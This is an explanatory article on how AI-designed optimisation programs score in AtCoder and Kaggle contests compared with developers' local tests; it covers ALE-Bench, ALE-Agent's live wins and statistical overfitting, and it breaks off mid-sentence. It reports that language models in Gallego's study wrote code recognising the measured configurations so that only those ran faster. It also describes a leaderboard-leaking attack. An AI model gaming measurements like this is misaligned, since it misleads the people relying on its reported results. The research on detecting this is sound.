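# Do AI-Designed Algorithms Beat Human Experts? Official Contest Scoring Compared with Developers' Own Tests

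## How contests score an algorithm, and why local scores can mislead

In an algorithm contest, entrants write programs for the same task and a judging system scores them automatically. Some contests mark each program right or wrong, while others rank entrants by a number, such as the length of a delivery route or the accuracy of a set of predictions. The optimisation contests on the Japanese platform AtCoder and the machine-learning competitions on Kaggle are of the second kind. Entrants in these contests usually cannot reach a perfect score, so they keep improving their programs until time runs out, and small differences in score often decide the top places.

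Large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, can now write such programs too. They usually work as agents, which means the model writes a program, runs it, checks the score and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. Developers of these systems often report that the results beat the best human work. How reliable these reports are depends largely on who did the scoring. In a local evaluation, developers run the program on their own machines and their own test cases. An official score comes from the contest platform's judging system. The two scores can differ even when everyone is honest and careful.

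### From local cases to a final ranking

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reproduces in full a task from a four-hour AtCoder contest. A courier must choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders spread over a square map. The route starts and ends at an office in the centre and must visit each chosen order's restaurant before its customer. A route of length T earns 100,000,000/(1,000 + T) points, so a route of length 4,000 earns 20,000. The program has two seconds per case, which is far too little time to find the shortest route, so a typical entrant writes a program that builds a reasonable route and then tries small changes to it until time runs out.

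AtCoder gives entrants the generator that produces the test cases, so they can create as many cases as they like, run their program on them and see whether a change improved the score. This is called local evaluation, and human contestants depend on it as much as AI developers do.

The entrant then uploads the program. AtCoder runs it on hidden cases (100 for the courier task, 50 to 300 in general) and posts the total score on a provisional leaderboard, a ranking that everyone can watch during the contest. In short contests, the provisional leaderboard becomes the final ranking when time is up. In contests that last a week or two, AtCoder runs the programs again after the close on a larger set of new hidden cases and bases the final ranking only on those results.

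Kaggle uses data instead of a case generator. Entrants download the test inputs without the answers and upload a file of predictions, often up to five times a day. Kaggle scores one part of the file for the public leaderboard and keeps the score on the other part private until the competition ends. The private part is a held-out test set, meaning data that gives entrants no feedback while they develop their solutions. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the split is meant to limit overfitting to the public data. A solution overfits when it exploits chance patterns in the examples used to score it and so does worse on new ones.

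An AI system can attempt a contest in several ways. In a live entry, it takes part while the contest runs, before anyone has published a solution. In a late submission, the developers send a program to the official judge after the contest has ended. The judging is as good as in a live entry, but human solutions may already be public, and the system or its developers may have seen them. In a rebuilt contest, researchers recreate the task offline, score the AI system's solution themselves and look up where that score would have placed among the stored human results. ALE-Bench, which the company Sakana AI developed with AtCoder, does this for 40 optimisation contests. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does the same for 75 Kaggle competitions.

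### Different cases, machines and opponents

The simplest reason local and official results differ is that the test cases come from different places. AtCoder's generator makes this a small problem for optimisation contests, because the local and hidden cases differ only by chance. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a competition ends. When it did, Chan and colleagues had to make a new test set from the public training data, usually using a tenth of it. They checked that the competition's example submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets. This check is sensible, but it relies on a single submission, which is usually a weak one.

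Hardware matters most in tasks with a time limit. A program that improves a route for two seconds will make more improvements on a faster processor, so the same code earns different scores on different machines. A slower machine can also push a program over the time limit, and in the courier contest, failing any one of the 100 cases reduces the whole submission's score to zero. Imajuku and colleagues rent servers that resemble AtCoder's and count elapsed time or processor time, whichever is larger. They warn that AtCoder does not publish exactly how its judge measures time and memory, so they cannot guarantee that their setup matches it exactly.

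A rank also depends on the opponents. Stored results include only what people had submitted when the contest closed, while an AI system tested later can use methods developed since. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their agents often use more recent technology than the human entrants had. Imajuku and colleagues note that AtCoder contestants who keep working after a contest closes often beat the best score from the contest. AI systems can also make far more attempts than people. The ALE-Bench developers' own agent wrote roughly 1,000 programs per task within four hours, which no human could do even in a two-week contest.

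Some of the differences favour the humans. Contestants can sometimes guess from the live leaderboard what kind of approach a rival has found, but an AI system in ALE-Bench has no live leaderboard. Agents in the main MLE-bench experiment had 24 hours per competition and a tool that checked whether a submission was valid without scoring it. These differences don't make the measured score wrong, but saying that a system would have placed fifth is a different claim from saying that it did.

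### The best of many noisy scores

Even with identical machines and cases from the same generator, a local score can be too high because it was picked as the best of many (the selection effect).

Suppose a search has produced N candidate programs that are in truth equally good. Each measured score equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Any single score is then a fair estimate. The highest one is not, because the search picked it for its luck. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t,

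e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N · e^(t²s²/2).

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality. The right-hand step holds because e^(tM) is one of the N terms e^(t·error) and so cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it becomes

E[M] ≤ s · √(2 ln N).

The expected best score therefore exceeds the true score by at most about s times the square root of 2 ln N. Increasing the number of candidates, N, from a thousand to a million raises this bound by only 41%. The value of s matters much more, and it depends on how many test cases the developer uses.

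If a program's result varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 5%, its average over a local test of 150 cases has a standard error of 5%/√150, or about 0.41%. When a search tries 25,600 equally good candidates, the best average is expected to exceed their true average by at most √(2 ln 25,600) standard errors, which is about 4.5 standard errors, or 1.8%. The exact expected excess is about 4.1 standard errors, so the winner will look roughly 1.7% better than it is.

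| Candidates | Upper estimate, √(2 ln N) | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Excess in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.3% |
| 25,600 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Comparing a hundred candidates already produces more than half the bias that comparing 25,600 does. Whether 1.7% matters depends on the contest. If the top ten human entrants score within 2% of one another, it could change an entry's rank by several places.

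The example overstates the bias because developers normally run every candidate on the same 150 cases. Some cases are easy or hard for all candidates, so their errors are correlated. If any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all candidates share, with standard deviation s√ρ, and a part of its own, with standard deviation s√(1−ρ). Only the second part can make one candidate beat another, so the expected excess shrinks by the factor √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.9, which is plausible when the candidates are all variants of one parent program, 1.7% falls to about 0.5%. The shared part still moves the local score by about 0.39% in a typical draw, but it is as likely to make the program look worse as better.

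In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found this kind of correlation in real contest data. When they repeatedly split the private data of a Kaggle competition at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together, presumably because related models failed on the same examples. They therefore compare two submissions with a paired test, which uses the difference on each example and so cancels the variation the two scores share.

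The assumption of equally good candidates is also a worst case. If the true differences between programs are much larger than s, the program with the highest score is probably the best one, and luck adds little to its score. A developer can also remove the bias by scoring the chosen program again on cases that were not used to choose it. With a public case generator, the developer only has to generate new cases and run the program again. With a fixed set of labelled data, the developer has to set some aside beforehand, which leaves less for training. A local claim is much stronger if the reported score comes from cases that were not used to select the winner.

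### How repeated queries leak the answers

The discussion so far applies even if every candidate existed before scoring began. But an agent or a persistent human reads each score before writing the next program, which can do more harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) defines adaptive overfitting as the advantage someone gains by using test-set scores, instead of scores on separate validation data, to choose settings.

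Blum and Hardt describe a deliberate attack that shows how large this advantage can get. Let the hidden answers be a list of n zeros and ones. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses, and about half of them beat 50% by chance, by an amount on the order of 1/√n. The attacker keeps those lists and takes the majority answer at each position. This combines their small advantages, so the final submission beats 50% by something on the order of √(k/n). The attacker has learned nothing about the task and will score 50% on new data. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard. Under Kaggle-style scoring, the leaderboard showed a large improvement, while the result on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

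Their proposed defence, the Ladder, limits when the judge reveals a new score. The judge compares each submission with the best result so far and reveals a new, rounded score only if the improvement exceeds a fixed step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score. Random guesses whose scores differ by tiny amounts now get the same reply, so the entrant can't tell which ones to combine in a vote. The proof counts the possible replies. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each change must exceed the step, so the displayed score can change only a limited number of times. An entrant could therefore see relatively few sequences of replies, and these could lead to relatively few submissions, so a standard bound on chance error can cover them all at once.

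With the right step size, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for Kaggle-style scoring under attack. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, ignoring constant factors, these are about 0.16 and 0.5. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), about 0.04 here, even if the entrant fixes every submission in advance. This lower bound has the same form as the selection effect, since s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A well-designed leaderboard can therefore stop most of the leak, but the best of many scores can still be high by luck.

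Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets its step automatically to one standard error of the paired difference, using 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition. The ranking barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to remove. They also found that an official ranking can order entrants whose scores do not differ significantly. Among the ten leading submissions on the public leaderboard, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first on the private data, after correction for multiple comparisons.

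*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. Small samples are a problem for any scoring rule. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, whose organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported around 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Nobody outside had seen those tasks, but the standard error on 100 pass-or-fail tasks can be as large as 5 percentage points, and reporting 10,000 scores gives many chances for a high score by luck.

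### Kaggle's entrants mostly did not overfit

The fact that an attack is possible doesn't mean it is common. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions. It compared each submission's public score, which entrants could see and react to, with its private score, which they could not. If entrants had been fitting their models to the public examples, public scores would have kept climbing while private scores stalled.

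That mostly did not happen. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one of these, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random draws from the same data. The other four had very small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

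The results are slightly less clear among the leaders, who have the most reason to tune their submissions to the public score. The researchers examined the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions and found deviations in two, each of about one percentage point and in opposite directions. A stricter statistical test found more small discrepancies than chance should produce. But that test assumes submissions are independent, and many entrants use the same software libraries, so it is hard to know how much of this is overfitting.

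Individual cases can look worse than the typical competition. In the Higgs challenge, a particle-physics competition on Kaggle with close to 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to the team's semi-automatic tuning of parameters against the public score, which the team described as playing the leaderboard. *Kaggle Chronicles* concludes from fifteen years of data that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but some of its plots show the competitions with the largest gaps, so the study by Roelofs and colleagues is better evidence about the typical competition.

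Blum and Hardt had offered an explanation four years earlier for why so many submissions from so many people did so little harm. An entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. The correlation between submissions also helps, because a thousand similar models offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones.

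Roelofs and colleagues studied scores and deliberately left out ranks, which limits how far their findings apply to claims about beating human experts. When many entrants have nearly the same score, ordinary noise in the private data can move them many places even without overfitting, so a reliable public score can still be a poor predictor of final rank.

### Does this hold for automated search?

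Roelofs and colleagues studied human entrants in classification contests, so their result may not apply to AI agents. An agent working locally isn't limited to five submissions a day, and it may write stranger programs than a person would. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether the result carries over is mixed.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. The researchers gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling. For up to several hundred rounds, an agent trained a model and received its score on validation data that the agent could not inspect. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout set but did not share those results with the agents. The validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. When the researchers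 replaced the numerical score with a simplified version of the Ladder, a single bit showing only whether a model beat the previous best, the agents did as well as before or slightly better.

Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. In another experiment, a new agent received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The new agent matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can contain little information specific to one validation set.

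The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers deliberately provoked this by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Access to the data therefore matters a great deal, and the number of examples probably does too. In the experiments where the agents did not overfit badly, the classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, while a developer of an optimisation program may have 150 cases.

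Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran search agents on Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. Choosing each run's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate, the share of attempts good enough for at least a Kaggle bronze medal, by 9 to 13 percentage points. That difference is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because some of the candidates chosen by test score must have scored well by luck.

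Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused the gap in *AIRA2*, a later study from the same group at Meta. In the older set-up, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could misdirect the whole search. The new system fixed the splits in advance, hid the answers from the agents and did the scoring outside their control. It also kept separate data for choosing the final submission.

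With fixed, hidden scoring, the agents' average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without such scoring, it stayed at about the 57th. Choosing the final submission using the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched set, which should not have happened if the agents had been memorising the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation had caused most of what earlier work called overfitting, but they allow that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

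Noise alone can make a local score misleading. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores from agents' own data splits agreed with the test results only 72.2% of the time.

Automated search looks much riskier when the test is small and the search can write arbitrary code. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on a full benchmark from its results on 32 selected tasks. The agent had data from six models and could see its prediction error on them. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the researchers had held back, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A search over a fixed menu of options has little room to overfit. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), automated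 methods searched a limited menu of models and settings for up to 200 rounds, and validation and test results improved together.

When a language model can write free-form code, it can make a program faster on the configurations being measured without making it faster on others. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models speed up programs for graphics processors. In each round the model proposed a new version, which was kept only if it ran faster on a few measured configurations, such as particular input sizes. After the search, Gallego timed the winner once on a configuration that had given no feedback. Of the 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not keep that gain on the new one. Two of the 16 had run into hardware limits. In most of the others, the model had written code that recognised the measured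 configuration and optimised only that case, though nobody had asked it to game the test. One cryptographic program became eight times faster on the measured configurations but ran 10% slower than the starting version on the new one.

Gallego's held-out configurations were new kinds of input rather than fresh draws from the same source, so the 30% failure rate doesn't predict how often programs would fail in a contest whose local and hidden cases share a generator. It is more relevant to a developer who tunes a program on a few fixed benchmarks and then calls it faster in general. The description of the final test also has to be hidden. For three of the tasks, the instructions had accidentally named the held-out configuration, and some of the winning programs contained a branch written for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and ran the search again, those branches disappeared.

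## An AI agent in AtCoder's optimisation contests: the ALE-Bench replica and the live results

Sakana AI has tested its optimisation agent, ALE-Agent, both on ALE-Bench (the offline copy of past AtCoder contests) and in live AtCoder contests. Comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of how well a carefully rebuilt contest can stand in for a real one.

### One problem and no known best answer

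AtCoder holds 10 to 18 Heuristic Contests a year, and about 1,000 people usually take part in each. Each contest has one new problem, which may involve routing, planning, a puzzle or the control of several moving agents. Nobody knows the best possible answer because finding it would take too much computing time. An entrant's program gets only 2 to 10 seconds per case.

Many strong entries use simulated annealing, in which the program starts with a complete answer and repeatedly tries a random change. It keeps every change that improves the answer, and keeps a change that makes the answer worse by an amount d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls towards zero. Early on, the program therefore accepts many bad changes, which lets it escape from answers that no small change can improve but that are far from the best. Another common method, beam search,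 builds an answer step by step and keeps only the most promising partial answers at each step. To do well, entrants also have to work out which changes are worth trying on the particular problem, and make the code fast enough to try as many as possible.

Official scoring differs slightly between short and long contests. In a short contest, which lasts about four hours, the same test cases determine both the provisional leaderboard and the final ranking, and AtCoder lets entrants resubmit every five minutes without penalty. An entrant could therefore see scores on the final test cases nearly 50 times, so the final ranking can contain a little of the selection effect. A long contest ends with a held-out test, on which AtCoder runs only each entrant's last program. All the live placings discussed below come from short contests.

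### How ALE-Bench rebuilds 40 contests

AtCoder had held 49 rated heuristic contests by May 2025. ALE-Bench covers the 40 whose problems AtCoder created itself, 23 of them short and 17 long. For each contest, AtCoder supplied the problem statement, a scoring program, a tool that draws a solution's behaviour, and the final ranking.

The full version of the benchmark also uses the hidden cases that decided the original contest, which avoids the problem MLE-bench had with Kaggle's secret answers. An AI system can test its programs on generated cases any number of times but gets only one evaluation on the hidden cases, so in this respect the replica is stricter than a live short contest.

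The benchmark places the AI system's score in the original contest ranking. In some contests, an entrant's score on each case depends on the best score anyone achieved, so adding an entrant can change everybody's total. For these contests, the benchmark recalculates all the human scores with the AI system included. It then converts the AI system's rank into AtCoder's performance number, which usually lies between 0 and 3500 and accounts for how strong the other entrants were.

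The servers that Imajuku and colleagues rented have the same processor model as AtCoder's current judge. Contests before the summer of 2023 used slightly slower machines, which could give a system tested today a small advantage. When the researchers reran some old solutions in the newer environment, the scores and rankings barely changed.

Leaked solutions are a more serious worry, because the problems are public and the oldest contest dates from March 2021. The benchmark's rules forbid agents to open web pages that mention AtCoder or the contest, but a model may have seen solutions during training. To check, Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance against the contest dates and found no noticeable change at its training cutoff. One of the researchers, who organises the contests and knows the leading human solutions, also read all 12 AI programs that had reached a performance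 of 2000 or more after repeated refinement. None resembled a human submission closely enough to suggest copying.

These checks make wholesale copying unlikely, but they are worse at detecting subtler help, such as a model remembering from a discussion which method had worked. With only 40 contests, and fewer after each model's cut-off date, a modest effect would be hard to detect. A live entry avoids this risk because the model cannot have trained on solutions to the new problem or discussions of it.

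### Average performance and rating

The first results, from spring 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Imajuku and colleagues tested 22 models in a "one-shot" setting, where a model could correct a program that failed to run but could not keep improving one that worked. OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, did best, with an average performance of 1044, compared with a human average of 1260. No model reached 2000 on any problem, a level that human contestants reach 8.5% of the time.

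Models did much better when they could keep working. Four of them spent four hours on each problem, receiving local scores after every attempt, and their averages rose by more than 400 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, also at its high setting, led with an average of 1520, which put it in the top 22.3% of human contestants. Its AtCoder rating of 2104 put it higher, in the top 11.8%.

Average performance is the mean over all the contests. A rating also combines results from many contests, but AtCoder designed it for people, who choose which contests to enter. If bad results lowered a rating much, strong contestants might stay away whenever they expected to do poorly, and few would risk an unusual idea. AtCoder's formula therefore raises a rating for high results and barely lowers it for low ones. This benefits an AI system that attempts all 40 problems, since one or two outstanding results can raise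 its rating a lot, while its failures have little effect.

o4-mini's results were more uneven than those of people rated 2050 to 2150. It reached 2400 in two of the 40 contests, or 5%, slightly more often than those people, who do so 4% of the time. But it reached 1600 in only 32.5% of contests, compared with 56.2% for the same group. That is slightly less often than even people rated 1600 to 1700, who reach it 33.9% of the time.

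Ratings also depend heavily on which contests count. Imajuku and colleagues chose ten harder and varied problems as a "lite" version of the benchmark. On these, o4-mini's average performance was 1411, only 109 points lower than on the full set. But its rating fell by 718 points to 1386, which moved it from the top 11.8% to the top 48.2%. None of its six results above 2000 happened to be on these ten problems. Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing AI systems by average performance, and these figures support that choice.

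Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), last updated in March 2026, includes much newer models. In its basic setting, a model produces 15 responses and is scored on the one with the median result on 50 local cases. Using the median avoids rewarding a lucky attempt, but it doesn't measure how well an agent would do by submitting its best program. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, takes its ALE-Bench results from this leaderboard and shows average performance by default.

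Stanford's AIMS Lab has published a table of results for 102 models on the 40 problems from Imajuku and colleagues, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The table records only whether the judge accepted each program, that is, whether it ran within its limits and produced valid output. The older o4-mini scores 98%, and Claude Fable 5 scores 96%. Nearly every recent model can write a valid entry, so acceptance rates are almost useless for predicting which ones would rank highly.

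### How ALE-Agent searches for a program

ALE-Agent combines an ordinary language model with a search procedure. Imajuku and colleagues tested a version that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent first gave the model the problem statement and prompted it for complete programs. It then ran each program on 50 local cases and ranked the programs by how often they produced valid output and by their score.

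The agent then took the most promising program that it had not yet developed further and requested 30 revisions of it at once. Each request included the program, its results on each case, the best program found so far and one of four pieces of advice, picked at random. One piece of advice was about speed, two were about improving simulated annealing and one was about beam search. For each request, the model planned an improvement and wrote it over three rounds, receiving test results between rounds, and the agent kept the best of the three versions. The agent repeated this process for four hours and produced about 1,000 programs per problem.

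Asking for 30 revisions instead of one helps keep the agent from getting stuck on a single unsuccessful idea. It also saves time, because the agent can wait for all 30 answers at once. A reasoning model can take several minutes to answer, while testing a program on the 50 cases took about ten seconds.

An experiment on the ten-problem set measured how much each part helped. A basic version, which developed one program at a time without the advice, averaged 1167. Adding the advice and the three rounds of revision raised this to 1264. Adding the wide search raised it to 1879, equivalent to the top 6.8% of contestants, and increased the cost per problem from about $11 to $100. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent using the same Gemini model, averaged 903 and often stopped early.

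Most of the gain therefore came from trying many more programs. Picking the best of 1,000 programs on 50 cases inflates the winner's local score, for the reasons given in the previous section. The 1879 average doesn't have this bias, because it comes from a single run of each chosen program on hidden cases.

### Two live contests in spring 2025

With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent competed as "fishylene" in two short contests, AHC046 and AHC047, the second of which took place on 18 May 2025. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, the agent finished 154th in AHC046 (top 16%) and 21st of more than 1,000 in AHC047 (top 2%).

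Simulated annealing suited AHC047. The agent used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the number of rare events, to estimate scores quickly instead of calculating them in full. It also widened the range of changes its annealing could try. Over the four-hour contest, it went from a solution good enough for 82nd place to one good enough for 21st. Sakana AI estimates that a person might revise a program at most a dozen times in that period.

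The agent also sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly went over the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, and kept polishing parts of a program that hardly affected the score. It did worse on problems where simulated annealing was a poor fit, or where the right approach depended on running experiments and thinking about the results.

### First place in AHC058

AHC058, held on 14 December 2025, posed an investment problem. Some machines produce apples, others build those machines, and others build the builders. The program had to plan 500 steps of purchases and upgrades. Investing in machines higher in the hierarchy takes longer to increase output but multiplies everything below them, so early choices largely determine how well the rest of the plan can do.

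ALE-Agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place on the provisional leaderboard. It then traded the lead with the contestant yosupo, went ahead for good after about two and a half hours, and finished first against 804 people. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation contest held in real time. An OpenAI agent had come second in AtCoder's world finals earlier that year.

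The winning program built a plan with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step, and then improved the plan with simulated annealing. Unusually, the greedy method assigned a "virtual power" to machines that were not yet running, so that they counted in its choices before they produced anything. The annealing was also unusual in including three kinds of large change that rebuilt big parts of the plan, as well as the usual small ones. The agent also made the simulation very fast, so the program could test more changes in the time available.

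Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected language models to struggle with it. Nochide thought a good greedy method would require insight from experiments, and that a high score would be impossible without it. The agent's logs did not contain that insight, and in Nochide's view humans still did better on the greedy part. After trying a vast number of variations, the agent won with a clever form of annealing that Nochide had not anticipated.

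Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the large changes mattered because small ones rarely move a plan from one overall investment strategy to another, so ordinary annealing gets stuck. The organisers had expected entrants to compare many rough strategies first and then refine the best ones. ALE-Agent and yosupo instead used large changes to switch strategy during the annealing, and Iwata thought ALE-Agent's more varied ways of rebuilding plans gave it the advantage. In earlier contests the agent had usually stayed within the range of solutions the organisers expected and done well through good implementation.

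Sakana AI published both comments, and Iwata is a co-author of ALE-Bench, so neither comment is fully independent. They are still quite specific, and they support a more modest description than Sakana AI's claim that the agent discovered a novel algorithm. The method surprised the problem's author, but a human contestant came up with the same central idea during the same four hours.

The margin was also small. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists 848,373,282 points for ALE-Agent and 847,674,723 for the best human, a difference of 0.08%. The gap between the best and second-best humans was about the same. A different draw of hidden cases might have reversed the top places. The previous section's example assumed 150 cases, scores that vary by 5% from case to case and a correlation of 0.9 between programs, which gives the difference between two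 programs a standard error of about 0.18%. The standard error for AHC058 may well be lower. ALE-Agent won under the same rules as everyone else, but a lead this small is weak evidence that its program was truly better than the runner-up's.

### Do the replica and the live results agree?

| Test | Models used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, five short contests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | average performance 2285 |
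| ALE-Bench, five long contests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | average performance 1474 |
| AHC046, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 154th, top 16% |
| AHC047, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21st, top 2% |
| AHC058, live | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1st, against 804 people |

The replica and the live contests agree fairly well on the 2025 version of the agent. Both place it well above the typical contestant and below the very best. Its two live placings are far apart, but its replica results were just as uneven. Of the ten rebuilt contests, the agent reached 2400 in two and scored below 1600 in three. Its best solution to AHC039, one of the ten, would have come fifth. The benchmark alone therefore gave reason to expect some excellent live results and some mediocre ones. Two live contests are too few to show whether the replica's results are slightly too high or too low.

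The benchmark's "top 6.8%" compares the agent's average over ten contests with the averages of regular contestants, while the "top 2%" in AHC047 is its place among everyone who entered on one day.

The AHC058 win doesn't confirm the benchmark result, because the agent had changed too much by then. It used newer models from two companies and spent roughly ten times as much on model calls as it had per benchmark problem. It also summarised the lessons from earlier attempts and used them when writing new programs. The full version in the benchmark experiment had left out its summary of past attempts, in case this made the candidate programs too similar. Sakana AI suspects that the new learning mechanism played an important part in the win, but says it still has to find out which parts of the design mattered most.

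ALE-Agent had been entering contests since the spring, and this was its first win. Its results across all of them give it a virtual rating of 2592, which would place it 66th among active users. That is roughly the top 1% if AtCoder still had about 6,100 active users, as it did in spring 2025. This rating is a better guide to its general level than the win, though it has the bias towards good days that Imajuku and colleagues described. It also has some error in the other direction, because ratings can understate the ability of anyone who has entered only a few contests.

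The agent does better in short contests than in long ones in both settings. Iwata said this about its live results, and the gap in the replica is about 800 points. One explanation is that trying hundreds of programs helps most when people have time for only a few, while in a two-week contest people can develop more sophisticated ideas. But in the replica the agent worked for only four hours on every problem, including long ones where the humans had between 199 and 343 hours. This may partly explain why it averaged only 1474 in long contests, which was still above the human average of 1257. That score therefore does not show the limit of what the agent could do in two weeks. After AHC058, Sakana AI itself listed tasks lasting several days among the things the agent still had to master.

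### Unequal computing power and unequal rules

During the four-hour AHC058 contest, ALE-Agent made 4,773 model calls, or about 20 a minute. Of these, 2,654 went to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. The total cost was around $1,300, with about $1,000 spent on the models and the rest on servers and other infrastructure.

By then the agent was also using a method that AtCoder had banned for everyone else. In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) prohibited contestants from using scripts to generate many programs with AI and select among them by score. It feared that contests would become "pay-to-win", decided by money and computing power. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) applied the ban from AHC049 onward and explained that recent research had shown how powerful the method was in short contests. Sakana AI says its study was the basis for the new rules. Sakana AI could therefore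 say in May that ALE-Agent competed under the same rules as everyone else, but in December the agent needed special permission.

Some of the 804 people whom ALE-Agent beat may have had AI help, because the June 2025 rules still let contestants ask a chatbot for ideas, have it write code from a description and use it to fix bugs. The rules did not let them automate the whole search, so the contest compared a fully automated search with people who had limited access to similar models.

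AHC058 shows that $1,300 and four hours can buy a program as good as the best contestants', at least on one problem. It is much weaker evidence that the agent reasons about optimisation as well as an expert does. Nochide thought that human thinking was still more accurate and that the volume of trials made the difference. The benchmark experiment also suggests that volume mattered, since the wide search brought most of the gain. A fair test of reasoning would give people and agents the same budget, and nobody has run one.

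Ordinary AI products have since made the old rules hard to enforce. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) notes that some chat services now run test cases and improve their own code repeatedly after a single normal request. A contestant could accidentally break the ban on automatic improvement. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) prohibits nearly all use of generative AI in short contests, starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026. Translation and approved code completion are still allowed. AtCoder again gave unequal spending as one of its reasons. It may later offer an official AI service with a fixed credit for each contestant, which would come much closer to a comparison on equal budgets.

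AtCoder plans to split its long contests into one division for people working without AI and another for people using it. *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposes that both divisions solve the same problem and appear in the same standings, with separate ratings. The standings would then regularly show how much AI assistance helps on identical hidden cases. The proposal names ALE-Agent as an example of a specialised tool that even the AI division would exclude, so the agent could compete again only as a special exception. Sakana AI does not appear to have announced any placings for the agent in 2026, so AHC058 remains its best-known live result.

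## Past AtCoder contests re-entered after they closed

In 2026 several research groups sent late submissions to AtCoder's judge for AHC058, the contest that ALE-Agent had won live, and for AHC039, an older four-hour contest. Most reported that their programs would have placed first. The official scores are hard to dispute, but the placings are more doubtful because the developers had advantages that nobody had during the contest.

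### How TTT-Discover learns from its own attempts

Most search systems, including ALE-Agent, leave the language model unchanged and improve only what goes into its prompts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, kept training the model while it worked on the problem. Their system, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The trained model only has to write one excellent program, so it doesn't need to be good at other problems, or even good on average at this one.

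A run has 50 rounds. In each round, the system picks eight of the programs it has found so far and asks the model for 64 new versions of each, or 512 programs per round and 25,600 in total. It runs every program on locally generated test cases and uses the score as the reward. A program that fails, or that exceeds the contest's limits of two seconds and 1,024 megabytes of memory, gets zero.

To choose the starting points, the system gives each stored program s a priority of

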